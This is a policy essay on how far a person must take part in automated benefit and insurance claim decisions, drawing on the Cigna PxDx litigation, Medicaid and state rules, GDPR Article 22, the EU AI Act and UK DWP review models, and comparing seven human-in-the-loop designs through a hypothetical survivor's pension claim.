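The regulation also requires plans to apply their terms consistently to similar claimants, which software does well. ERISA's rules give plans good reasons to use software early in a claim and to have a person decide the appeal.

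### The Cigna litigation

The best-known American dispute over this kind of delegation concerns Cigna, a large health insurer. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks claims for certain tests and treatments. Each claim has one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's coverage policies list the diagnoses that justify each procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list, the system can approve payment automatically. Otherwise it sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to sign off on a refusal.

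In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the doctors were signing these refusals in bulk. It found that they had signed more than 300,000 in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit", and said 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

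If the reported average is right, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors were formally in the loop, since a refusal needed a doctor's approval.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna denies that the 1.2-second figure is accurate. According to Cigna, the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could overturn a refusal on appeal if they received evidence that the patient needed the treatment.

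Cigna's strongest argument is that many of these claims require little judgment. If a coverage policy excludes a test for a particular diagnosis, a doctor doesn't need to work that out separately for each of 50 claims with the same two codes. But this assumes that the codes describe each patient accurately. A doctor who never opens the file can't notice that someone entered the wrong diagnosis or left one out. An appeal could correct the mistake, but Becker's reports that the savings may come partly from members who don't appeal.

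In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the usual sense of the word, though the case doesn't depend on the label.

The wording of the insurance policies mattered more. Six patients who sued in California alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used the system and approved the refusals.

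Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, Cigna's reading of the promise would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He let three of the patients proceed with the claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Two of them could also pursue a claim under California law, which allows only licensed doctors and other qualified health professionals to make such refusals.

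At that stage the judge had to assume that the factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate. The fiduciary claim rested on the plan's own promise, so an insurer whose plan did not mention medical directors might do better under ERISA, though it could still face state laws that require a person to make the decision.

The court dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but it let them amend. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx at all because they had no evidence to contradict a Cigna medical officer's statement. The officer said that the system always produces a particular kind of letter when it leads to a refusal, and that these three had no such letters.

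A patient sees the refusal but not the process that led to it, so this problem is likely to recur. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several cases have denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, which is hard to disprove. A patient who learns of the process early can also lose claims by suing too late. Randall Rentsch lost two of his three claims this way, partly because the complaint alleged that a 2016 letter had mentioned PxDx. Cigna later denied sending him that letter.

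The patients decided not to amend their complaint. By August 2026, two of them remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties planned to question its last corporate representative in mid-October. They proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a wider class of patients. The court's schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

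A similar case, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing depositions. That testimony should make it clearer what Cigna's doctors looked at before they clicked.

### Does a court defer to a decision that nobody made?

Under *Firestone*, if a plan gives its administrator discretion, a court asks only whether the administrator abused it. A judge who would have paid the claim may therefore have to uphold a reasonable refusal. Should the court still defer if the plan grants discretion to an insurer, but the insurer's software refuses the claim and nobody looks at it?

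The argument against deference is that courts defer to someone's judgment, and here no one exercised any. The closest rulings involve plans that missed the deadline for deciding an appeal, so the law treated the claim as refused. In *Jebian v. Hewlett-Packard* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states held that courts should usually review such a refusal afresh, because the administrator had not used its discretion. The Department of Labor's regulation treats disability claims similarly. If a plan seriously breaks the claims rules and the claimant sues, it treats the claim as refused "without the exercise of discretion by an appropriate fiduciary".

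There is also a reasonable argument for deference. The plan gave discretion to the insurer, and the insurer used it when its staff wrote the coverage policy and approved the software. Applying one considered rule to 10,000 similar claims may be fairer than having 50 tired employees decide them one at a time. Some courts have also been willing to defer when nobody responded to an appeal. In *Southern Farm Bureau Life Insurance Co. v. Moore* (1993), another federal appeals court held that the standard of review was the same whether the administrator had refused the appeal or let the deadline pass.

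These cases are only analogies, because an administrator that runs software has at least chosen a rule, unlike one that lets a deadline pass without acting. The Cigna ruling does not settle the question either. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed, without deciding, that the deferential standard applied, and found that Cigna's reading of the words "medical director" in the plan failed even under that standard. Whether to defer to the individual refusals would have mattered to the claims for unpaid benefits, but those had failed for a different reason.

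A court could sensibly review an insurer's policy separately from its application to a particular patient. If Cigna's doctors studied the evidence and decided that a test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis, they used judgment, and a court can defer to that policy even though software applies it. But if nobody at the insurer considered whether the patient had that diagnosis, or had some other condition that made the test necessary, the court has no judgment to defer to and should look at the evidence for itself. To receive deference on this point, the insurer would need to show that someone had opened the patient's file.

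## When must a person decide a claim?

A patient must sue before a court can examine whether anyone opened their file. Some laws require a person to take part in the decision itself, though none of the main American or European ones requires this for every claim. Federal Medicaid rules require it when a health plan refuses care. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, constitutional due process entitles people to a hearing before the government stops certain benefits.

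Some of these laws would allow an agency employee to sign everything the software proposes without opening a file.

### When the answer is no

Private health plans run much of Medicaid under contracts with the states. The federal rule for these plans, 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3) (eCFR, *Coverage and authorization of services*), requires that any decision to refuse a service, or to approve less of it than the doctor requested, "be made by an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs.

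Suppose a doctor requests 40 hours of home care a week for a man with dementia. The rule lets the plan's software approve all 40 hours by itself, but if the plan wants to offer only 25, an expert has to make that decision. The rule therefore requires a person to make the decisions that can hurt patients by limiting their care, but it doesn't require anyone to check the software's approvals for errors.

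The rule doesn't mention automation. MACPAC reads the word "individual" as implying a human, but notes that nothing explicitly bars software from refusing care. There is also no equivalent rule for fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays for care directly. In June 2026, MACPAC published four recommendations:

1. Federal officials should issue guidance that the existing rule requires an expert to review and authorize every full or partial refusal on grounds of medical necessity, and that each refusal must rest on an individual assessment of the patient.
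2. They should amend the fee-for-service rules to require an expert there too.
3. They should explain to states how to use existing reviews and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
4. States should require plans, through their contracts, to disclose how they use automation and how they test it.

The commissioners approved each recommendation by 17 votes to 0, but they can only advise. The change might also be modest in practice, since the states and plans MACPAC interviewed said people already review refusals made on medical grounds. No study has compared rates of wrongful refusal with and without automation, so it is unclear whether such review prevents many of them.

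Under the present wording, a plan whose doctor signs denials without reading them can argue that an individual with expertise made each decision. Along the lines of Judge Drozd's ruling against Cigna, a patient could reply that pushing a button isn't making a decision. MACPAC's first recommendation would strengthen the patient's case, because a doctor who has seen none of the patient's records can't have made an individual assessment. But the patient would still need to prove what the doctor looked at, and MACPAC doesn't propose that plans record it.

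Other parts of the same regulation affect how carefully the doctor reads. A plan may not pay reviewers in a way that rewards them for refusing necessary care, but it could still pay them per file, which rewards speed. The deadline for an ordinary decision has fallen from 14 days to 7 for contract periods starting in 2026, so a plan that is short of doctors has more reason to hurry them. From 2026, plans must publish the share of requests they refused and the share they approved after an appeal. A high rate of successful appeals could signal problems with the original reviews, but it is an imperfect sign because many patients never appeal.

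MACPAC's two recommendations on human review cover only decisions about medical necessity. One state told the commission that its system automatically denies requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information, and sends the doctor instructions for resubmitting. That seems reasonable for a blank field on a form. It works less well if the doctor's office never resubmits, because the patient goes without care and no expert has considered whether he needs it.

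### State laws on refusals

By December 2025, seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization, and MACPAC counts six that require a person to review refusals. California's SB 1120 (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, so signing a refusal without reading the case would not satisfy the law.

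It is less clear whether California lets software approve care by itself. MACPAC's table of state laws lists both approvals and refusals as the professional's decisions, but the main text of its chapter mentions only refusals. If the table is right, California insurers lose much of the speed of automatic approval.

Arizona's HB 2175 (2025) requires a licensed professional to review each refusal individually. The reviewer must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This wording bars a doctor from clicking through refusals in a batch, because he would be neither reviewing each case individually nor judging it independently.

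Maryland and Nebraska don't allow an AI-based algorithm to be the "sole basis" for denying care. That phrase is weak on its own, because an insurer can point to a doctor's signature as a second basis. Both states add stronger requirements. Nebraska, for example, requires a doctor or clinical peer to make every adverse decision.

These two states also cover only AI-based tools, whereas California, Illinois and Texas include rules-based algorithms. The difference could determine the outcome of a case about a system like Cigna's. Beneficiaries' advocates told MACPAC they prefer the broad definition because simple rules can also do harm. One had found a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to refusals for many people.

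None of these laws applies to every patient in the state. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that ERISA would probably override them for self-insured employer plans, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

The Trump administration wants to go further and displace many state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the administration proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. Congress had not passed such an override when MACPAC reported in June.

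An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so insurers still have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. KFF treats the future of state consumer protections as an open question. A law that requires a doctor to decide every medical refusal, whatever method the insurer uses, would probably be safer from pre-emption than one that names AI. The federal Medicaid rule can't be pre-empted because it isn't a state law.

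A rule that requires a human decision only for refusals can also miss people whom nobody formally refuses. *AllotNet* (Nowak 2026) describes software for allocating humanitarian aid that ranks households for a human reviewer but may not reject any of them. If there is money for 1,000 households, the one ranked 5,000th will still get nothing. Nowak cites a program in Togo that used phone data to look for the poorest 29 percent of people. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach. The rule would do little for these people, because the ranking excluded them.

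### When software makes the whole decision

The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to send Congress a plan for modernizing its computer systems (section 701(b)). According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the plan had to describe how VA would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end."

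VA lists its principles for automation in its *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023). Employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits. Automation should not "lack intermediation", infringe claimants' due process rights, weaken VA's duty to notify them or reduce the workforce of the Veterans Benefits Administration.

Medicaid's rule leaves approvals to software if the plan wishes, but the PACT Act principles expressly cover them. Under these principles, an employee should take part even when a widow is about to receive everything she asked for. The law is weaker than the principles sound, however. It told VA to explain how it would incorporate them, which is not the same as prohibiting end-to-end grants. (The inspectors asked VA to check with its lawyers whether the plan complied.)

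An employee who presses a button between the software's decision and the payment would arguably supply the "intermediation", since the process would no longer run entirely by itself. It is much harder to argue that this employee decides anything. VA's plan is better on disability claims because it gives employees full discretion to accept or change the software's results.

Requiring an employee for every grant would mostly add delay when VA already knows the spouse's identity and the amount due. The same plan reports that in fiscal 2021 VA made more than 19,700 burial allowance payments within one day of learning that a veteran had died. VA could have prevented its later burial underpayments more cheaply by keeping the rules current than by having an employee open every claim.

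Unlike the PACT Act, which gives VA a planning duty, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to refuse someone a pension clearly meets this test.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organization may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A national law that authorizes automation must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 further restricts decisions based on health data, which affects most disability claims.

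Under the exception for national law, Germany's social code lets benefits agencies fully automate a decision unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter. It allows full automation only if a statute permits it and the agency has no discretion or other room for judgment, a condition close to the line between ministerial and discretionary work.

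The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to add a person, so that the decision no longer depends "solely" on software. European data protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which don't bind courts. Under the guidelines, the person counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count, so signing decisions without reading them is unlikely to be enough.

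### The SCHUFA ruling

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

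The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would struggle to get an explanation, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

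Suppose a contractor scores benefit claims for fraud, and an agency's staff suspend payment in 98 of every 100 cases with a high score. By the same reasoning, the contractor has made an automated decision, even though an employee signed each suspension. If staff investigated every high score and suspended payment in only 30 of every 100 cases, the score would look more like a reason to investigate. But the court didn't say how often the recipient of a score must depart from it. Its ruling also concerned contracts, so a claimant would have to argue that it applies to public benefits too.

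The fact that staff agreed with the score in 98 percent of cases doesn't prove that they were careless, either, since the score might be very accurate. The agency would need to show what the staff examined before they agreed with the score.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new law, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

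This definition makes clear that a token signature is not enough. But the Act also makes automation easier, because an organization usually no longer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It can do so if it tells the person about the decision, lets her make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention if she wants it.

A UK pension scheme could therefore let software refuse a member's request to retire early, if the refusal depends only on her age and years of service. If an administrator signed the refusal without reading it, that would not make it a human decision, but it would not make it unlawful either. The scheme would owe her the safeguards with or without the signature. In effect, a person has to consider her case only after she has received the refusal and objected.

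The rules are tighter for an ill-health pension because the scheme would be using medical data. It could automate that decision only with the member's explicit consent, or if a contract or the law called for the decision and there was also a substantial public interest. If a reviewer signed off without reading the case, the decision could be unlawful, so the scheme would have good reason to record what the reviewer read.

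### When the law treats the system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their purpose. Nowak explains that the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Most private pension funds would fall outside this category, as would a charity using the same software for its own program, unless it acted for a public authority.

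Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved the date for benefits systems to December 2027.

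The AI Act doesn't require a person to decide each benefit claim. An authority might comply by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, which is known as human-on-the-loop oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR applies separately, so an authority that complies with the AI Act may still need a legal basis for a fully automated refusal.

The Act covers what an overseer must be able to do in much more detail than what the overseer must do with a particular file. An agency would breach it by having a junior clerk sign decisions with no training and no power to disagree. An agency that gave the clerk training, that power and a working override button would be in a stronger position, even if she never used the button.

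In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget set similar rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Under the memo, AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact.

Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems. They must test each system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements in writing.

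Under the memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't exempt a system by having someone sign off on its decisions. But the memo requires only oversight that suits the use, so the agency decides whether someone must read every file. The memo also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a private Medicaid plan.

Neither the AI Act nor the memo treats software as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote, and this gap matters for benefits. VA's system for survivors' claims may use AI to read documents, but its granting step is rules-based. There is a good case that the memo does not cover this step, even though no employee takes part in it. An agency could then face stricter duties for a language model that drafts a recommendation for an employee than for older software that pays claims without one. This makes some sense if the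 concern is unpredictable software, but a claimant who receives the wrong amount is no better off because a simple rule produced it.

### A hearing before benefits stop

American due process protections apply regardless of the technology used. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible could recommend stopping the money. The recipient could object in writing but got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

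The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to take place before the city cut off benefits. A person who depends on welfare may have no other way to live while she waits for a decision, and the Court thought many recipients could not realistically argue their case in writing. The city had to give her timely notice with detailed reasons, and let her appear in person, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons for it.

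*Goldberg* doesn't require a person to make the first finding. Software could flag a recipient as ineligible and generate the letter, as long as she can contest the finding before the money stops. The same condition would apply if a caseworker signed the letter.

If the letter says only that "the system found you ineligible", she can't prepare an answer. If it says that the agency's records show wages of $900 a month from a particular warehouse, she can bring evidence that the worker there is someone else with the same name. An agency that can't explain its software's result this specifically will struggle to give proper notice, no matter how many employees approve the result.

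The Supreme Court limited the right to a prior hearing in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned Social Security disability benefits. It weighed the recipient's interest against the government's, including cost, and considered the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedures would likely help. It held that a full hearing could wait until after payments stopped, partly because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and partly because the decisions usually rest on medical reports. Recipients still got notice and a chance to respond in writing before payments stopped.

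Software could change the outcome of this balancing. A faulty rule that wrongly ends thousands of people's benefits raises the risk of error, which supports more protection before payments stop, but giving each person a hearing would also cost far more. Due process protects people who already receive a benefit more strongly than first-time applicants, because the Supreme Court has never held that applicants have the same constitutional protection.

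A hearing official clearly can't just sign off on the software's finding. If the recipient brings pay stubs that contradict the wage record, and the official confirms the finding without considering them, the decision doesn't rest on the evidence from the hearing. But the recipient usually has to ask for the hearing. If she doesn't open the notice or can't understand it, her benefits can lawfully stop without anyone having looked at her case.

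## Where can a person be placed in an automated process?

The law often requires a person somewhere in the process but lets the administrator decide where. An employee who reads a file before payment can catch errors that an employee who only hears appeals will never see.

Administrators use the phrase "human in the loop" for both arrangements and several others. MACPAC notes that people often apply it to health plans whose software either approves a request without anyone reading it or refers it to a human reviewer.

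*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" works much like "greenwashing", because it makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. In early robotics, the loop was a circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and a human supervisor could join it. A benefit decision has no such circuit. In everyday use, a colleague keeps you "in the loop" by sending you information that you normally don't act on. An employee who gets a daily list of completed payments is in the loop in that sense, but has no control over the payments.

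The objection to the circuit metaphor is mostly about wording, and an agency could drop the metaphor while its staff still approved decisions without really reviewing them. The paper's practical questions are more useful. They cover who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. It also matters whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless someone stops it. The paper doesn't show how common humanwashing is, because its proposed survey of how often people override these systems hasn't been done yet.

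### One claim and seven designs

Suppose that Rosa applies for a monthly survivor's pension after the death of her partner, Daniel. The pension goes only to a lawful spouse, and the rules require a marriage record. Rosa's file doesn't have one, but Daniel's death certificate names her as his wife. She is entitled to the pension if they married abroad in 1978 and lost the certificate, but not if Daniel never divorced his first wife.

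The administrator's software mistakenly marks a marriage as proven when a death certificate names a spouse, because whoever wrote the rule let it accept the certificate as proof.

There are at least seven places to put a person in this process. The table shows what that person would need to see, change and record for each design to work, though real systems may provide less.

| Design | What the person sees | What the person may change | What the person must record |
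|---|---|---|---|
| The machine grants and people handle the rest | Only claims the machine did not grant | Anything in those claims | The evidence and the reasons for the decision |
| The machine recommends and a person decides | The recommendation and the file behind it | The recommended result | What they read and why they agreed or disagreed |
| The machine selects cases and a person investigates | The selected claim and why the machine selected it | The payment, after investigating | What they asked for and found, including "no error" |
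| Confident cases pass and uncertain ones go to a person | Claims on the uncertain side of a threshold | The result, but not the threshold | What settled the doubt |
| Two people must act before money moves | The file and the proposed payment | The second person may block or return the payment | Both names and what each person checked |
| People check a sample afterwards | Some of the finished claims | Past awards, and the rule if an error recurs | Each error, its cause and its correction |
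| A person appears only on appeal | Only decisions that claimants contest | The contested decision | The reasons, and any fault found in the software |

### The machine grants and people handle the rest

The software checks the claim against its rules and pays if the claim meets all of them. If not, it leaves the claim undecided and puts it in a queue for an employee.

Some Medicaid plans and state programs let software make decisions. They told MACPAC that it only approves requests or refers them to a clinician, and that people make all denials on medical grounds. Most of the tools are rules-based algorithms that apply clinical criteria. They are more common for scans, medical equipment, dental care and drugs. Some also choose the reviewer, for example by sending a drug request to a pharmacist. VA's system for survivors' claims follows the same pattern.

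Under this design, Rosa gets her pension quickly and nobody opens her file. An employee would find the gap only if the software had checked for a marriage record and found none. If Daniel was still married to his first wife, the administrator may pay the wrong woman for life.

Wrongful grants like this are hard for outsiders to notice. State officials can see what share of requests a plan fully or partly denies, and interviewees told MACPAC that states might detect automation only if it noticeably changed that share. A tool that approved too many scans would lower the denial rate, which would probably look like good news. The cost of a wrongful grant depends on the benefit. A plan pays for an unnecessary scan once, but a pension fund pays a wrongly granted pension every month, so it has more reason to check its automatic grants later.

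The design can also be slow for anyone the software doesn't approve. If the administrator fixed the faulty rule, Rosa would wait for an employee while a neighbor with a local marriage certificate got paid the next day. People who married abroad, changed their names or have few electronic records would wait more often. One state official told MACPAC that Medicaid patients may have less of a "digital footprint" than the general population. Claimants can't appeal while they wait, because they haven't been refused. If the administrator cuts staff because software now handles the easy claims, the queue could grow. The administrator should set a deadline for the claims it sends to employees and publish their waiting times separately.

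Partial approvals can also go unreviewed. Medicaid's managed care rule requires an expert to decide them, but that works only because the doctor requested a specific amount of care. Rosa asks for her pension without naming an amount. If the software starts it two months late or leaves out an addition, the administrator will count the claim as granted, and Rosa will have no figure of her own to compare it with.

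One remedy is to have the software pay the undisputed amount at once and send any question about the rest to an employee. For example, it could start paying Rosa's pension from the later date while someone checks whether she qualifies from the earlier one.

### The machine recommends and a person decides

The software can gather the documents, apply its rules or model, and display a proposed result that takes effect only after an employee accepts or changes it. VA's Automated Decision Support for disability claims is close to this design, but it does not recommend a result.

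Whether the employee catches the missing marriage record depends largely on her screen. If it shows "Spouse: confirmed. Recommendation: grant", she has to open the documents to discover that anything is wrong. If it shows "Marriage record: none. Spouse named on death certificate", she can see the problem in seconds. MACPAC warns that human review may fail if reviewers aren't thorough, or if the presentation of a request biases them toward agreeing with the software. (How often real reviewers catch such errors is a separate question.)

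The order of the steps matters too. The administrator could ask the employee to enter whether the marriage is proven before it shows her the software's answer. She would then have to look for the record herself, which takes longer but gives the administrator a second opinion. If she sees the software's answer first and has to write a reason only when she disagrees, agreeing is easier.

Some designs let a person change the rules as well as individual results. In Nowak's proposed aid-allocation software, a person can veto a household's place in the queue and set the weight of each criterion in the ranking. Setting the weights would let a reviewer correct a bad rule for every household, but it could also let her introduce one. Nobody has yet trained the software's model on real data.

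### The machine selects cases and a person investigates

This design is usually used for benefits already being paid. Software picks out claims that seem likely to be wrong, and an employee asks the claimant for evidence and decides whether to change the payment.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The model helps choose claims for a check called a Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the check can find that DWP is paying someone too much or too little, or that there may be fraud.

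DWP set up these reviews in 2022. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewing agents, some of them working for an outside contractor. By March 2025, agents had reviewed over 1 million claims, with "expected" savings of over £1 billion, or about £1,000 a claim. DWP aims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

A DWP spokesperson has since put the savings at £1.7 billion, IBTimes UK reports. That figure covers the whole review program, so it doesn't show that the model works. To find out what the model adds, DWP would need to compare the claims the model selects with claims selected at random or by the existing method.

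The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, says that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. The rest put someone through the process without finding an error.

If a better model doubled this rate to 42 percent, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews, and far fewer correctly paid people would have to prove their case. But DWP has a large savings target and thousands of agents, so it might well review as many claimants as before and find more errors instead.

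The dispute is partly about how heavily the reviews burden claimants. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, warned early on that the reviews would cause distress and extra work for claimants, many of them vulnerable. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. These interviews can show how a review goes wrong but can't establish how often that happens.

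Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman whom DWP repeatedly reviewed even though it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. DWP could reduce this kind of harm without a model, for example by barring a second review within a year unless it has new evidence.

Claimants also complain of not knowing why DWP chose them. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against state surveillance, objects in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that DWP demands documents "with minimal explanation". DWP answers that it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. This is a fair reason not to publish the exact criteria, since fraudsters could learn to avoid them, but a weaker reason not to tell a claimant that, say, her housing costs prompted the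 review.

DWP also stresses that a member of its staff will always make the decision on a case selected for review. That protects the claimant's money to some extent, but by the time an employee decides that her payments were right, she has already had to find the documents and worry about losing her income.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what proportion of those referrals proved justified. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave neither figure. Her answer is compatible with the trial, because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and may or may not lead to a fraud inquiry, though a claimant who receives a demand for documents may not see the difference between the two.

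DWP is adopting the same design elsewhere, with banks selecting cases. Under a power it first used in October 2026, it asks banks to flag benefit recipients who may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" and only shows where further enquiries may be necessary.

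Under this design, Rosa would already be receiving her pension when the model scored her case. If the model had been trained mainly on cases of hidden savings, a missing marriage record might not affect her score, and the payments would continue. If she were selected, the investigator would ask for the record and find that it was missing, perhaps years after the first payment. Rosa might then owe the administrator a large sum, or she might be a lawful widow who has to trace a 1978 certificate from another country to keep her income.

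### Confident cases pass and uncertain ones go to a person

The software gives each claim a confidence score, and a manager sets a threshold. The software decides the claims on one side of the threshold, and an employee decides the rest. Unlike a system that can only grant claims, this one may also refuse a claim without human review if its confidence score is high enough.

DWP's system for Universal Credit advances is a close example, although its score measures the risk of fraud rather than the software's confidence. An advance helps a new claimant pay bills before the first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that scores each request before DWP pays it. An agent then decides the requests that the model refers. DWP reports that it made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

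According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the DWP's anti-fraud model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. But the direct savings have been small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that agents rejected about 7,000 requests in three years, saving under £5 million. This figure doesn't include any fraud the model may have deterred.

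The number of rejections also doesn't show how many honest applicants waited for an agent while they had no money for rent. A committee of MPs asked DWP to consider reporting how many legitimate claims its models delayed or reduced, and whether this affected particular groups (PublicTechnology, *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*). Big Brother Watch says internal DWP documents it obtained show consistent and statistically significant bias in the advances model. Its analysis of that model and several pilot tools mentions disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness. A disparity means that honest people in some groups are more likely to have to wait, though it may be justified if real fraud rates differ between groups.

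With the faulty rule, the software treats Rosa's marriage as proven, so her claim passes without being flagged. A model trained on past claims might do better. If nearly every earlier widow had a marriage record on file, Rosa's claim would be unusual and could get a low confidence score, even though nobody had written a rule about it. An employee would then look for the reason and probably find it.

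The employee can decide Rosa's claim but can't change the confidence threshold. If a manager lowers it from 99 percent to 90 percent to clear a backlog, thousands of claims may lose human review without any reviewer agreeing to it. The manager should have to record the change and the reason for it.

### Two people must act before money moves

Under separation of duties, one employee prepares an award and another authorizes it, and the system releases no money until both have acted. VA's manual process for survivors' claims uses this arrangement. It makes it harder for a dishonest employee to pay a friend and gives the office a second chance to notice a mistyped bank account number.

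A second review is less reliable when both employees rely on the same mistaken information. If both work from a summary that says "Spouse: confirmed", the second will probably repeat the first one's error, and Rosa's award will go through. The second employee may also check less carefully because she assumes her colleague has already read the file.

The administrator can avoid this by giving the second employee a different task, such as entering the page number of the document that proves each fact. When she reaches the marriage, she has no page to enter, so she has to stop the award or explain why she accepts the death certificate as proof. Her entries also leave a record that an auditor can check.

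Assigning a second employee to every claim is expensive, so an administrator might assign one only for large back payments, changes of bank account, and awards that would be hard to recover.

### People check a sample afterwards

In this design, the software finishes the claims, and staff later reopen some of them and work out the right answer independently. VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service does this kind of quality review on automated grants.

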